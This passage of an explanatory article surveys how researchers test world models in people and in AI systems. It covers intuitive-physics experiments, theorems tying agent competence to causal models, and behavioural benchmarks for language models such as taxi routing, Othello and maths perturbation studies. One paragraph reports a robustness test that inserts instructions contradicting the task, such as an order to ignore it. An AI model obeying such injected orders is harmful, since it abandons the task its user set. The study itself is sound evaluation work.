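In two of the five starting positions, the model predicted little or no fallacy, but people committed it anyway. Its equations also limit the gap to 1 − s times the pair's own probability, or 13% of that probability when s is 0.87. For the pair that people rated at 44.69% in the first cannonball experiment, the limit would be 5.8 points, but the actual gap was 7.29 points. The difference is within the margin of error, but the match is not especially close.

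Bass and colleagues didn't test the other kinds of scene, but the equations can be applied to some of them. When a ball can reach a tube only by bouncing off a wall, g₀ is close to zero, so s is the single rating divided by the rating for the pair. That is 31.03 / 34.73, or 0.89, close to the value from the cannonballs. The two balls and the bucket would need an s of 0.77 or less. The tower is harder to explain, because the red block is part of it whichever question people are answering. People would have to ignore one of the block's possible weights rather than the block itself. Leaving objects out doesn't explain the reversed events, because that question named both objects.

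Whether the reply saves the simulation theory depends on how people decide what is relevant, which Bass and colleagues leave open. Their own experiment could have proved them wrong, because they specified in advance where the error should appear and where it should vanish, and they were mostly right. But without a rule for relevance, a theorist can explain any new error by naming something people must have left out. For instance, Bass and colleagues suggest that people who expect an object dropped from a plane to fall straight down may be running a simulation that ignores the object's forward speed. This may be right, but it is hard to see what would disprove it. Davis and colleagues had warned in 2021 that once a simulation can leave parts of the world unspecified, little distinguishes it from other kinds of reasoning.

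A fairer test would mention the cannonball in both questions, for example by asking how likely the pink ball is to end up on the grass whether or not the cannonball hits it. The fallacy should disappear if people leave out only what the question doesn't mention, but remain if they combine their simulation runs in a biased way.

### The cut pendulum

The form of the answer matters too. Suppose somebody cuts the string of a swinging weight. If they cut it at the end of a swing, the weight is still for an instant, so it drops straight down. If they cut it at the lowest point, the weight is moving sideways, so it keeps moving forwards as it falls. At 2 metres per second, with the ground 1.25 metres below, it falls for about half a second and lands about a metre ahead.

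Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different physical intuitions exist between tasks, not domains*, asked people to draw the weight's path after the cut. The drawings were poor, and often wrong even in their general shape. The researchers also asked people to place a bucket to catch the weight, or a blade to cut the string so that the weight would reach a target. People did much better at these tasks, and their choices were consistent with accurate physics plus some uncertainty. But people in the drawing task had seen only a diagram on paper, while the others had watched the pendulum swing, so the researchers ran a second experiment to find out whether the difference came from the kind of answer or the presentation.

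Davis and colleagues use this case against the simulation theory. People clearly don't apply accurate physics to all solid objects, or even to all questions about cut pendulums. The theory that people sometimes use accurate physics makes no general, testable predictions until somebody specifies when they do. Davis and colleagues add that the same physics covers spinning gyroscopes, and people find a gyroscope's behaviour hard to believe even when they are holding one.

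Smith, Battaglia and Vul answer that people use different systems of knowledge for different tasks, one of which is accurate. *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics* gives a reason to expect people to use the accurate system when they place the bucket. They need a precise position, which a simulation provides and a simple rule about falling objects doesn't. People also answer questions about a pendulum more accurately if they first imagine it moving. Ullman says more generally that the classic errors largely disappear when researchers use realistic, moving scenes instead of sketches and descriptions.

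This is a good answer to anyone who claims that people have no accurate physical knowledge. It only partly answers Davis and colleagues, because once the results are known, it is easy to explain why people simulated in one task and not another. A full answer requires a theory that predicts in advance which method people will use.

### Accounts that mix simulation and rules

Sometimes people answer before a simulation could have finished. In a 2013 experiment that Davis and colleagues describe, Smith, Dechter, Tenenbaum and Vul showed people a ball bouncing around a table with obstacles and two coloured targets. People kept updating their guess about which target the ball would reach first. A noisy simulation matched the timing of their guesses in most scenes. The exceptions were scenes where every possible path led to the same target first. A simulation still has to follow the ball from bounce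 to bounce in such a scene, but people found the answer much earlier, probably because they noticed that there was only one way out.

Balance beams provide a more detailed test. A beam tips towards the side with the greater torque, which is weight multiplied by distance from the pivot. Three blocks at distance 2 have a torque of 6, and two blocks at distance 4 have a torque of 8, so the beam tips towards the two blocks. Someone who assumes that the heavier side always goes down will get this wrong. Davis and colleagues count such errors against the simulation theory because a balance beam is a kind of tower, and the perceptual noise in Battaglia and colleagues' tower model can't explain them.

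*Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics* reports how 98 people predicted, from realistic pictures, whether beams would balance or tip. Some beams carried odd shapes or blocks of wood, brick and iron, and others had wide or off-centre pivots. In the account that fitted best, people first check whether the beam is symmetrical, and if it is, they answer that it will balance. If it isn't, they use one of two methods. In an estimated 56% of cases, they go straight to simulation. In another 36%, they first check whether one side is noticeably heavier. If so, they predict that it will go down, and if not, they simulate. They guess in the remaining 8%.

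This mixture was right on 50.6% of judgements and people on 52.8%, and its accuracy on individual beams correlated with theirs at 0.89. Simulation alone fitted worst of all the versions the researchers compared, and the traditional rules alone also fitted worse than the mixture. When the researchers looked at each of the 98 people separately, the mixture fitted better than simulation alone for 85, though clearly for only 42, and better than rules alone for 73, though clearly for only 26.

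A mixture has more freedom to fit the data than either of its parts, so its predictions for new data matter more. Without refitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the accuracy of 27 new people on beams that combined the earlier variations. The mixture also explained the old puzzle of why people do better when the difference in torque is large, even on beams that a fixed rule treats as identical. A noisy simulation would produce this pattern, because errors in seeing the blocks are less likely to change the answer when one side has a much greater torque.

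In the last experiment, the researchers tried to change which method people used. Everyone practised on 30 beams and saw what happened to each one. In 20 of these, one side was heavier and the other side's blocks were further out. The heavier side went down in 16 of those 20 for one group and in four for the other. Both groups then judged the same 150 new beams without feedback. The first group chose the heavier side 50% of the time, and the second group 36%. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 49% and 46%, even though they relied on the weight rule to different degrees.

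This helps predict when people will simulate. They seem to use a rule more when experience suggests that it works, and the researchers argue that people balance accuracy against mental effort. But the researchers couldn't measure how much effort each method takes, and showed only that the observed mixture would be efficient under a fairly wide range of assumptions about that effort.

Ullman places this work among the hybrid accounts, together with *Blending simulation and abstraction for physical reasoning* by Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2025). Hybrid accounts hold that the mind has several modules for physical reasoning and combines them or trades one off against another depending on the context. Davis and colleagues also allow for a mixture, but they expect simulation to be a small part. In July 2026, Ullman wrote that there was no strong consensus on which account is right.

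### Five designs that carry over to machines

Researchers can use the methods from these experiments on a language model without first settling how people think.

The most direct test is a conflict case, such as a beam with more weight on one side and more torque on the other. The practice experiment with the beams shows why a tester should record which wrong answers a model gives, not only how many. Two models with equal scores may rely on the same rule to different degrees, and the direction of their errors can reveal this difference.

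A tester can also look for errors that a simulation should not make, as in the cannonball experiments. This is easier with a language model than with people. The tester can ask the two questions in separate conversations, so that the first answer can't influence the second, and can repeat each question many times to average out random variation. Both questions should mention the same objects. Otherwise, a model that considers only the objects mentioned could fail the test even though it represents each one correctly.

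Tests based on response time are harder to apply to language models, because a transformer's number of layers is fixed. But when a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can stop it partway and ask for an answer. If the model answers correctly before its written steps reach the relevant event, it is probably using something other than those steps, just as people did not rely on step-by-step simulation when the table's layout determined where the ball would go.

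The pendulum experiment is a reason to ask a model about one situation in several ways. For a board game, a tester could ask the model to choose the next move, list the pieces on the board, and say whether a given move is legal. As with the water glasses, failing one of these tasks wouldn't prove that the model has no representation of the board, and passing another wouldn't prove that it uses one for every task.

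Finally, a tester could measure transfer, since Battaglia and colleagues' simulation transferred to new tasks with almost no refitting. The tester could train a model to predict moves in a game, then count how many examples it needs to learn a different task that depends on the same board. A model with a usable representation of the board should need fewer examples than one that has learned only which moves tend to follow which.

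## What can be proved about competence and world models

The five designs test one system at a time, while a theorem can cover every system that performs well enough, however it works inside. But good performance on training data proves very little, because many different rules fit any finite set of examples.

If the earlier lamp with one push-button is recorded for ten moments, with a press or no press at each, there are 1,024 possible records. If a model gives the right final state for 1,000 of them, there are still about 16.8 million (2²⁴) ways to answer the other 24, and only one follows the lamp's actual rule. With 100 moments there are about 10³⁰ possible records, so any real training set omits nearly all of them, and the model's answers for those depend on its inductive bias.

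D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is how fast the disease passes between people and D is how many days someone stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 5 grows at 0.1 per day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. In the standard equations for epidemics, however, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and 30% at the peak of the second. A forecaster with only the early case numbers can't tell them apart, even with exactly the right equations.

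Neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test pictures, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

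The researchers also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which a model could either follow the meaning or guess from the share of women in a profession. The correlation between a copy's gender preferences and US employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so copies with almost the same score relied on the stereotype to different degrees.

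Sometimes a heuristic raises the score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they found suspicious. Training rewards a model for using such marks.

### Competence when conditions change

Performance across many changed conditions is a much stronger requirement, and it supports stronger conclusions. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt to prove this in their 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. But as Richens and Everitt point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the proof shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, so a regulator that did the same thing in every state could meet this condition.

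Richens and Everitt's own theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff, which depends on the decision and on the environment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's regret measures how far its policy falls short of the best one:

regret = average payoff of the best policy − average payoff of the agent's policy

A causal model of the environment lists which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is, given its causes. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret after each of a large set of changes to the environment, its choices exactly determine the causal model of the variables that bear on the decision. If the regret is small, the choices determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The theorem holds for almost all environments; the exceptions are those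 in which the numbers happen to cancel.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent chooses between boots and shoes before crossing a lawn. Boots earn 2 points if the lawn is wet and lose 1 if it is dry, while shoes always score 0. A researcher wants to find p, the probability that the lawn is wet when the sprinkler is on, by watching only what the agent wears. She tells the agent that she will turn the sprinkler on, but that with probability 1 − q she will also cover the lawn and keep it dry. The lawn is then wet with probability qp, so the average payoff for boots is

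2qp − (1 − qp) = 3qp − 1

The best choice changes from shoes to boots when q passes 1/(3p). If the agent switches at q = 0.5, p must be 2/3. (If p is below a third, boots never pay in this arrangement, so she soaks the lawn instead of covering it.)

She repeats this with the sprinkler off and finds, say, that the lawn is wet 1/9 of the time. The two probabilities differ, so the sprinkler affects the lawn. Then she leaves the sprinkler alone and finds an overall probability of 5/9. The sprinkler must normally be on 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/9 = 5/9. She has now inferred a causal model of the garden from the choice of footwear alone.

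An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. If its regret is at most 0.05 points, a switch at q = 0.5 shows only that p is between 0.63 and 0.70. Causal links with effects smaller than this margin can go undetected.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well after any direct change to a variable, such as fixing its value, and after any random mixture of such changes. It must also know which change has happened. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise one fixed choice would always be best. The decision must not influence the parts of the environment that determine the reward. This last condition fits prediction tasks, such as labelling pictures, but excludes most robots and game players.

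Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents that influence their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan did this in 2025 for sequences of decisions. The paper also considers agents that are not told about a change and must keep the relevant information in memory.

### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers changing goals instead of changing environments. The agent acts repeatedly in an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. It can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The agent has a failure rate of at most f if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − f) times the best possible chance.

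The world model here is the set of transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action leads from one state to another. Suppose pulling a lever releases a ball with unknown probability p. A researcher gives the agent an either-or goal, which it can meet by pressing a red button and then getting at most k balls from ten pulls, or by pressing a blue button and then getting more than k. The first button the agent presses shows which option it is pursuing. As k rises, red becomes easier and blue harder, so an optimal agent switches from blue to red when k reaches the median number of balls.

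If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two balls is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so the switch comes at k = 3. The median always differs from p times the number of pulls by at most one, so the researcher can conclude that p is between 0.2 and 0.4. With 1,000 pulls and a switch at 300, p must be between 0.299 and 0.301.

An agent that sometimes fails may choose the less likely option when the two chances are close, which blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered probability is at most

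√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

Each pull adds two sub-goals, so 100 pulls correspond to a depth of 201. At that depth, for an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.053 if the failure rate is 0.1, and at most 0.16 if the failure rate is 0.9. Increasing the depth to 20,001 lowers the second limit to 0.016. For an event with a probability of 0.001, a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 201 allows an error of 0.0033, which is more than three times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent without having learned much about rare events.

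Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

However, the researchers also proved that even perfect performance on goals that end after a single step puts no useful limit on any transition probability, so depth is essential. If one lever releases a ball 30% of the time and another 20%, an agent that needs one ball on its next pull only has to pick the better lever. It would behave the same way if the probabilities were 90% and 5%.

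### Extensions and an objection

The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that do, and to environments that the agent can't fully see. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise, in the lever example, an agent could toss a coin to choose between red and blue and then pursue that option as well as possible. Its choices would reveal nothing about p, yet it would succeed half the time whatever p is, which is always at least half the best possible rate.

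Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that one failure rate holds for all goals. They prove that if a suboptimal agent acts only on the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal deep enough that the agent's failure rate on it is higher. Small losses can add up, so an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate at each sub-goal may be down to 37% after 100 sub-goals and under 1% after 500.

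Lu and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it weakens one of the theorem's more striking consequences. In principle, even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it doesn't exceed that rate at very great depths. The new result implies that imperfect agents of this kind eventually do exceed it.

One proposal is to certify a world model one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.05 and a depth of 100, the error is at most about 0.019, compared with 0.073 from the earlier formula. A tester can then certify the transitions that matter to an agent's task, even if the rest of the agent's model is wrong. However, the procedure checks the agent's behaviour against the true probability, so the tester must already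 know that probability. This makes the procedure more useful for finding where an agent's model is sound than for learning about an unfamiliar environment.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about information recoverable from an agent's choices. They would apply even to a lookup table, like the one for tic-tac-toe, that listed the right action for every situation and goal. A researcher could work out the lever's probability from the table, although nothing in it calculates with that probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The theorems therefore establish only part of what the definition of a world model requires.

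The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, and no network could store a separate answer for each one. A real system therefore probably uses a more compact method than such a table. This argument is separate from the theorems, and it doesn't establish what the method is.

The two kinds of competence also require different knowledge. Suppose the sprinkler and the lawn always change in the same time step. An agent that is good at many goals has to know which combinations of sprinkler and lawn states follow from its actions, but not whether the sprinkler wets the lawn or a wet lawn sets off the sprinkler. An agent that copes with outside interference also has to know which one causes the other.

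Neither theorem establishes much about a system that is competent only in a narrow range. A single task may require little information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that a policy that is optimal for one reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full model of an environment that size can need 1,900 separate probabilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two internal models can fit everything an agent does in one domain and still lead to different decisions outside it.

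The theorems support only limited conclusions about a language model, because they require low regret across a vast range of changes or goals. No tester can check that whole range, and a high benchmark score is evidence about only one part of it. The theorems are more useful in reverse. If a system lacks a good causal model of its environment, then under the theorem's assumptions some change must cause it to do badly, so a conflict test that exposes the problem must exist, though the theorem doesn't help much with finding it.

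### Parity in eight steps or one

Suppose a system passes every such test. It may still not be simulating anything. Whether the lamp is on after a series of presses is what mathematicians call the parity of a string of bits, where 1 stands for a press and 0 for no press. The string 10110101 can be worked through in two ways:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
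| **Input** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Step by step: lamp on (1) or off (0)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Adding: presses so far** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Someone filling in the second row has to work out each entry after the one before it, but could work out all the totals in the third row at once. The two rows agree at every moment, because an odd total means the lamp is on.

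Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do the adding in a single layer. The layer's attention mechanism combines information from different positions and can add up all the inputs so far. The other part of the layer determines whether each total is odd or even. Like PhysNet with its falling towers, the network can therefore give the correct state at every stage without computing it from the previous one.

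A third method combines neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one remains. Here the first pair of inputs flips the lamp, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third and fourth each flip it. After the second round, the results are a flip for the first half of the string and no change for the second. The third round combines these into a flip overall. This method takes three rounds for eight inputs and ten for 1,000. Each intermediate result describes what a stretch of inputs does to the lamp, whatever state it was in before.

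Some systems allow an even shallower shortcut. Liu and colleagues' results for a sequence of T inputs are:

| System and method | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| Any finite system, one step per layer | T |
| Any finite system, combining neighbours | Grows with the logarithm of T |
| "Solvable" systems | Depends on the number of states, but not on T |
| Moving left and right along a line with a wall at each end | 2 |
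| Parity | 1 |

A system is solvable if it can be built using only counters that return to zero like a clock and memory cells that an input can overwrite. A system that tracks the order of five objects as they are reshuffled is not solvable. Liu and colleagues proved that for non-solvable systems like this one, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can handle sequences of every length, unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. Whether they are the same was a major open question in 2022, and the expected answer was that they differ.

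These proofs show which shortcuts a transformer can contain, but not which ones it will learn. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 different systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every finite system, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of answers right on new sequences of the same kind. With so few layers, these transformers must have used shortcuts of some kind. But training was unstable, and accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. When the researchers had a network write out each state and gave it a bias towards recent text, it learned the step-by-step method and kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences.

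Adding is still not a heuristic, because it gives the right answer for all 256 possible strings of eight bits, as does going step by step. The rule "any press means the lamp is on" is right for only 129, the 128 strings with an odd number of presses and the one with none. So when researchers find that a network does not step through the states, they still have to determine whether its method is exact, and over what range. One way to test this from outside is to check whether the network treats two histories alike whenever they lead to the same state, an idea computer scientists formalise as the Myhill–Nerode criterion.

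## Behavioural tests of language models

The cannonball experiments compared people's answers with one another instead of with the truth. The Myhill–Nerode criterion makes a similar test possible for a language model trained on sequences, such as the moves of a game or the turns of a taxi ride. If two openings lead to the same position in a board game, any moves that can legally follow one can legally follow the other. If they lead to different positions, some sequence of moves must be legal after one and illegal after the other, or there would be no reason to count the positions as different. If C(s) is the set of all legal continuations of a history s, then

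s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state exactly when C(s₁) = C(s₂)

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test by comparing the legal continuations with the ones a model accepts. A language model gives every possible next step a probability. In the paper's main tests, a model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 1%.

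Checking single next steps is easier than checking whole continuations, and a model that always accepts exactly the legal next steps must also accept exactly the legal continuations. But a model can be nearly perfect on next steps without tracking the state at all. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which two players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

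### A map with three streets

Suppose three two-way streets run end to end from west to east, joining corners A, B, C and D, and every trip starts at A. A model has learned to count the easts in a trip and to stop offering east after three. It ignores the wests in this count, although it never offers west at corner A. Every turn it offers is legal, so it passes any test of single next turns. The continuation "east, east" exposes the problem:

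| Trip so far | Corner | Is "east, east" possible? | Does the model accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| east | B | Yes | Yes |
| east, east, west | B | Yes | No |
| east, east | C | No | No |

The first two trips end at the same corner, but the model treats them differently. Vafa and colleagues call this a compression error, because the model did not compress two histories into one state. To measure compression precision, they take two histories that lead to the same state, sample continuations that the model accepts after one, and check whether it also accepts them after the other. In the practical version of the test, the pair scores zero if the model rejects any of these continuations after the second history.

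Distinction measures compare histories that lead to different states, such as "east" and "east, east". The tester looks for the shortest continuations that are possible after "east" but not after "east, east". On the real map, the only one of up to three turns is "east, east". The model also accepts this continuation after "east" and rejects it after "east, east", so its distinction recall, the share of real differences that it reproduces, is 1. But it treats "west, east, east" and "east, west, east" the same way, although both are possible from either corner. Only one of the model's three differences is real, so its distinction precision is 1/3.

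### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For a realistic test, Vafa and colleagues used public records of where taxi rides in Manhattan began and ended, and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street links. From these, they generated routes and wrote each as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set contained the shortest routes. Another contained routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower or faster than usual, as in traffic. The third contained random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on each set to predict the next direction, without giving them the map.

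The models were good at navigation. For starting points and destinations that had not appeared together in training, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could also read the current intersection from the models' activations. The new measures gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Number of routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
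|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in traffic | 31 million | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model's compression precision was also 100% when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, but it fell to 50% when they used full continuations.

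A model with a good map could score badly on compression precision because of occasional slips. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories. If each continuation had 25 turns, there would be 750 chances to disagree, and a random disagreement on about one turn in a thousand would halve the score.

To test this explanation, the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They asked the model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced each route on the real map. When the model gave a direction that no street followed, they added a new street, choosing the one that let the rest of the route make sense for as long as possible. Some streets on the resulting map ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct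 routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. The comparison is mostly visual, but it suggests that the model's problem was worse than occasional errors.

The researchers then forced the models off their routes. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

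| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest in traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 68% of trips that long would have no detour. When the researchers forced the legal turn that the model had ranked lowest, 66% of the shortest-route model's trips were valid. So a single detour was probably enough to make a trip invalid in most cases.

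Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained their own model on the shortest routes and got almost the same results. Its compression precision was 0.108, and 69% of its routes were valid after detours at a rate of 1%. They then trained models to predict up to eight turns ahead and to match those predictions to the activations the model would have after actually taking the turns. Compression precision rose only to 0.143 and the share of routes valid after detours only to 73%, while distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

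### Random and purposeful training

Changing the routes in the training data made a much bigger difference than changing the training method. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so they provide almost no information about how to recover from one. Random walks include many kinds of pointless turns, and the model has to predict what can follow each.

The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-route model and had far more training data. The traffic model was as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model, but it did no better than the shortest-route model on compression or detours. Variety is therefore a more likely explanation than size, although the experiment doesn't completely separate them.

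Some of the low scores are also a little unfair to models trained on purposeful routes. Distinction recall requires a model to accept legal continuations even when they are inefficient. A model that gives a pointless loop less than a 1% chance reflects its training data correctly but scores lower as a result. The compression test also used histories from random walks, which are very different from the shortest routes. This objection applies less to the detour results, because after a detour the model only has to find some valid way to the destination.

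Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. They tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games, which did about equally well on next moves and on probes of the board. The championship model had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while the synthetic-game model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' choices, the championship model completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic-game model.

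Expert play may therefore be a poor way to teach a model the rules of a game, because experts avoid most of the positions that the rules allow. Most human writing is also purposeful, so models trained on it may have similar gaps, but neither experiment tested this.

### Logic puzzles

The same test works on models trained on ordinary text. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should judge any further clue the same way after either pair.

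GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Across the eight models, compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, and no model's distinction recall was above 0.57. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are out of date.

Scoring was strict here as well, since a model had to be consistent on all five sampled clues. If it misjudged clues at random 16% of the time, it would be consistent on all five in only about 21% of cases, which is GPT-4's score. The test shows that GPT-4 was unreliable at a task closely related to one it could do perfectly, but not whether it had a distorted representation of the seats or made mistakes when using a good one.

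### Familiar problems with something changed

Coherence tests need a domain with exact rules. Other tests take a familiar problem and change its surface or one of its rules, while keeping the reasoning it requires. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), for example, Wu and colleagues asked models to add numbers in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In base ten, 47 + 35 is 82. In base nine it is 83, because 7 + 5 makes one nine to carry, with three left over. The problem is a conflict test because someone who understands carrying can adapt the method, while someone who has only memorised sums will probably answer 82.

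*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) describes how Mirzadeh and colleagues built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. They turned 100 school maths problems from a popular test into templates, then changed the names and numbers to produce 50 new versions of each. The 25 models they tested were consistently less accurate on the new versions. Adding a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

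Newer models handle changes of wording better. Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests by rephrasing them, adding spelling mistakes, changing the layout or surrounding the question with irrelevant text. It tested four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The stronger models mostly handled changes in wording, spelling and layout well.

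Two other changes caused trouble for all four models. One added instructions that contradicted the task, such as an order to ignore it. Every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its normal value at some level of severity. This probably reflects which instructions a model follows more than how it does arithmetic. The other change gave the problem an impossible premise, and the models tended to calculate an answer anyway. This is better evidence that they were applying a procedure without regard to the situation described. But the same models reliably refused to answer when essential information was missing, so they didn't apply a procedure to everything that looked like a maths problem.

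### Is the altered problem simply harder?

A lower score on altered problems doesn't show that a model was relying on familiarity if the changes also made the problems harder. Most people would add more slowly and make more mistakes in base nine, even if they understand carrying.

Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions of problems in GSM-Symbolic tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although the benchmark's creators had said otherwise. They retested 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy, and four of those changes were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers.

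They also changed the worked examples in the prompt. In some versions, the models had to write a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant with any of the four new prompts. This suggests that much of the apparent failure of reasoning was due to arithmetic or the format of the prompt. However, the retest used only 100 original problems. For a model that gets 85% of them right, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so the retest could easily have missed a real drop of a few points.

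Wu and colleagues dealt with the objection differently, by pairing each altered task with easier questions that checked whether the model had understood the new rule, such as which number comes next in base nine. A model that can count in base nine but can't add in it has understood the instruction. It may still find the addition harder for the same reasons a person would, so the check rules out a misunderstood rule but not every other explanation for the failure.

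A score on altered problems is hard to interpret without a control. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models to work out the consequences of changed premises. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 overall, which leaves room for improvement. But the test had no matching questions about the unaltered world, so the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the changed premises and how much from having to write a long causal explanation.

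### Checking the rule as well as the answer

Another approach is to ask the model which rule it used. This is easiest with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of 480 simpler puzzles, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4 solved 25% of them in an early test.

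By 2025, OpenAI's o3 could solve about three-quarters of the grid puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. They then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong.

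With medium reasoning effort, grids written as text and the option of running Python code, o3 got 76% of answers right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people, although the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the human rules. The text version represents colours by the digits 0 to 9. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3's rule depended on which colour had the larger digit. The rule worked only because the odd colour out happened to have the larger digit in both examples.

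When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, their answers underestimated how well they understood them instead. Only 29% of o3's grids were right, while 40% of its rules were the intended ones. It often understood the puzzle but misread the picture or drew the answer incorrectly.

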